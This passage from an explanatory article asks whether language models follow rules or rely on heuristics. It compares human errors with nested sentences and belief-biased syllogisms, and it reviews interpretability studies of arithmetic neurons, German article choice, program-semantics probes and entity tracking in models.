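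Wrong answers are most useful when the tester has a particular heuristic in mind, and partial scores are less informative. GPT-5-mini got 51 percent of the fuzzed programs completely right and, on average, 82 percent of the variables in each program, so it got about 63 percent of the variables right in the programs it failed. That rules out a total breakdown, but a local slip and a heuristic that fails only on some constructs would both leave many variables correct. Shrinking the failing programs would do more to distinguish these two explanations.

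### People fail too

People also make mistakes on deeply nested structures. Consider this sentence:

*The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated.*

Many readers accept it, although it lacks the verb for "the maid". Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that English readers rated sentences like this no worse than the complete version, in which the maid "was cleaning every week". Shravan Vasishth and colleagues later found that German readers, who are used to several verbs at the end of a clause, did not show this illusion in German. Practice with a structure evidently affects how well people handle it, even when they know the grammar.

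Logic that conflicts with belief has a similar effect. In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard gave people arguments like this one:

*No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.*

The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. People accepted 71 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10 percent of those with unbelievable ones. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues later found similar effects in language models. The operator swap creates the same kind of conflict between what the supplied rules imply and what experience suggests.

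These findings make an error weaker evidence of a missing rule, since few would say that someone fooled by the cigarette argument can't reason. But people get this benefit of the doubt because, given time, paper and a hint, they often find the mistake themselves and avoid it in the next example. A tester can check whether a model does the same. If it does, it has a similar claim to knowing the rule, but not if it repeats the mistake after a hint.

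Researchers disagree about what a fair comparison between people and models requires. Lampinen used worked examples to bring models up to human level on nested sentences. He also re-examined the human results and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first, and that they improved during the experiment. He concluded that people and models should get comparable preparation.

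Even with equal preparation, people and models have different limits. A reader struggles with the sentence about the maid and the apartment partly because its beginning has faded from memory. A Transformer can refer back to every word of its prompt, so a tester can't assume that its errors come from the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues also note that people tend to get better at a repetitive task with practice, while the models in their experiment got worse.

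### Evidence from inside models

Behavioural tests can't show directly how a model reached its answer. For arithmetic, researchers have tried to find out by changing the activity of individual neurons and watching the effect.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as "226 - 68 =", which the models had to answer immediately. They replaced a neuron's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, 1.5 percent of the total, were enough to produce correct answers. Of these, 91 percent responded to a recognisable pattern. For example, one neuron became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range.

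Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. Accuracy fell less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm.

Rough patterns can together determine an exact answer. For example, 226 - 68 = 158. The only numbers from 150 to 180 that end in 8 are 158, 168 and 178, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. A network that detected the range, the last digit and the remainder perfectly would always get such problems right, even though no single neuron had computed the difference. Whether such a set of patterns amounts to a rule depends on how reliably the network detects each one.

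The heuristics in Llama 3 8B are not perfectly reliable. On average, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. The errors therefore seem to come more from weak combined support for the correct answer than from a missing heuristic.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some of these neurons belong to a more orderly method, in which the model works out the units, tens and hundreds separately. In Llama 3 8B, the paper identifies a neuron for even results among those that handle the units, and one for results from 900 to 999 among those that handle the hundreds. The paper examines only a small sample, but the finding suggests how heuristics could be parts of a procedure instead of an alternative to it.

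Accuracy also depends on how the question is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama 3 8B the same 2,520 multiplications in three forms. It got 97 percent right as Python code, 75 percent as plain arithmetic and 65 percent as word problems. The important neurons were largely the same in all three forms. When the model solved a problem in one form and failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

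Naganna and colleagues infer that the model used the same mechanism in the successful and failed runs, but that the mechanism was in the wrong state when the model failed. That would make the failures slips. However, the successful run had already worked out the answer to the same problem, and the researchers copied activity from the layers where the answer appears, so they may have corrected the errors by supplying the answer. The transfer shows that the shared neurons can deliver a correct result, but not that the failed run was close to computing it.

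Both studies tested older models on problems with numbers below about 1,000, and the models answered without writing out their working. A model that writes out long subtraction might follow a quite different procedure, with small sums like these as its steps.

*Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) examined how six models choose between the German words for "the". The choice depends on the noun's gender and its case, which marks its role in the sentence. The same word can serve several combinations of gender and case. For example, *der* is both the masculine subject form and the feminine form for an indirect object. The researchers calculated how a model's parameters would have to change for it to prefer another article in one combination, made a small change of that kind, and checked the effect on the other combinations. If the model worked from gender and case,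 the effect should be limited to that combination or spread to grammatically related forms. If it had memorised which words go with which contexts, the effect should spread wherever the same article appears.

Researchers found some of each. In one German model, an adjustment to favor *die* over *der* for feminine nouns in the genitive raised the probability of *die* there by 1.9 percentage points. It also raised it by 0.7 points for masculine subjects, which have *der* in common but differ in gender and case. The most similar adjustments for the same pair of articles also shared an average of 75 to 90 percent of their 1,000 most important parameters, compared with 39 percent in a control group whose articles were all different.

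Drechsel and colleagues take this as evidence against a purely rule-based mechanism. The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a model that followed the rules perfectly would need some mechanism for producing the word *der*, and every use of the word could share it. The same objection applies to the spillover. The effects were also small, mostly under one percentage point, partly because the researchers limited the changes to avoid damaging the models' general ability. The largest model, with 3.2 billion parameters, showed less spillover than the others. The study adds to behavioural testing a warning that near-perfect grammar can rest on associations between words, which might fail with unusual nouns or sentences.

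Jin and Rinard (2023) present evidence on the other side in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a Transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program came with five examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the training text never showed the positions in between. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new before-and-after examples.

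Jin and Rinard then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the robot's intermediate position and direction, and whether an obstacle was in front of it, from the model's internal activity. The best probe averaged 82 percent accuracy across the three. A probe can be misleading because it might compute the robot's position itself from a record of the commands. To check for this, the researchers trained other probes to read where the robot would be if the commands had different meanings. If the model's activity held only a record of the commands, both kinds of probe should have done equally well, but the probes for the altered meanings did worse. The model's activity therefore seems to reflect what the commands actually do.

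A model trained only to predict text can thus come to represent what a program means, which a high score on writing programs wouldn't establish by itself. However, these programs had no loops or conditions, and a model with a partial record of the robot's state may still execute them incorrectly.

Larger models trained on ordinary text don't always keep a running record of changes they read about. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three models, including Llama 3.1 70B, descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them. The models then had to say what one box contained. Just before CodeLlama 13B answered, probes could tell whether an object was in that box with nearly 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes for the location of every object mentioned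 stayed below 30 percent. The model gathered the relevant information at the end, once the question had named the box, rather than updating the contents of all the boxes as it read.

This shortcut works for many stories, but Tang and colleagues found that the models handle removal poorly in some cases. When a story takes an object out of a box, the models attach a kind of tag that makes the object's name less likely for every box, not only that one. This should cause errors when one apple leaves a box and another stays in a second box. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict failures that existing tests had missed, confirmed them in the models' answers, and partly repaired them by cancelling the tag. A fuzzer might have found the same failures by chance, but the researchers could choose which stories to try because they knew about the tag.
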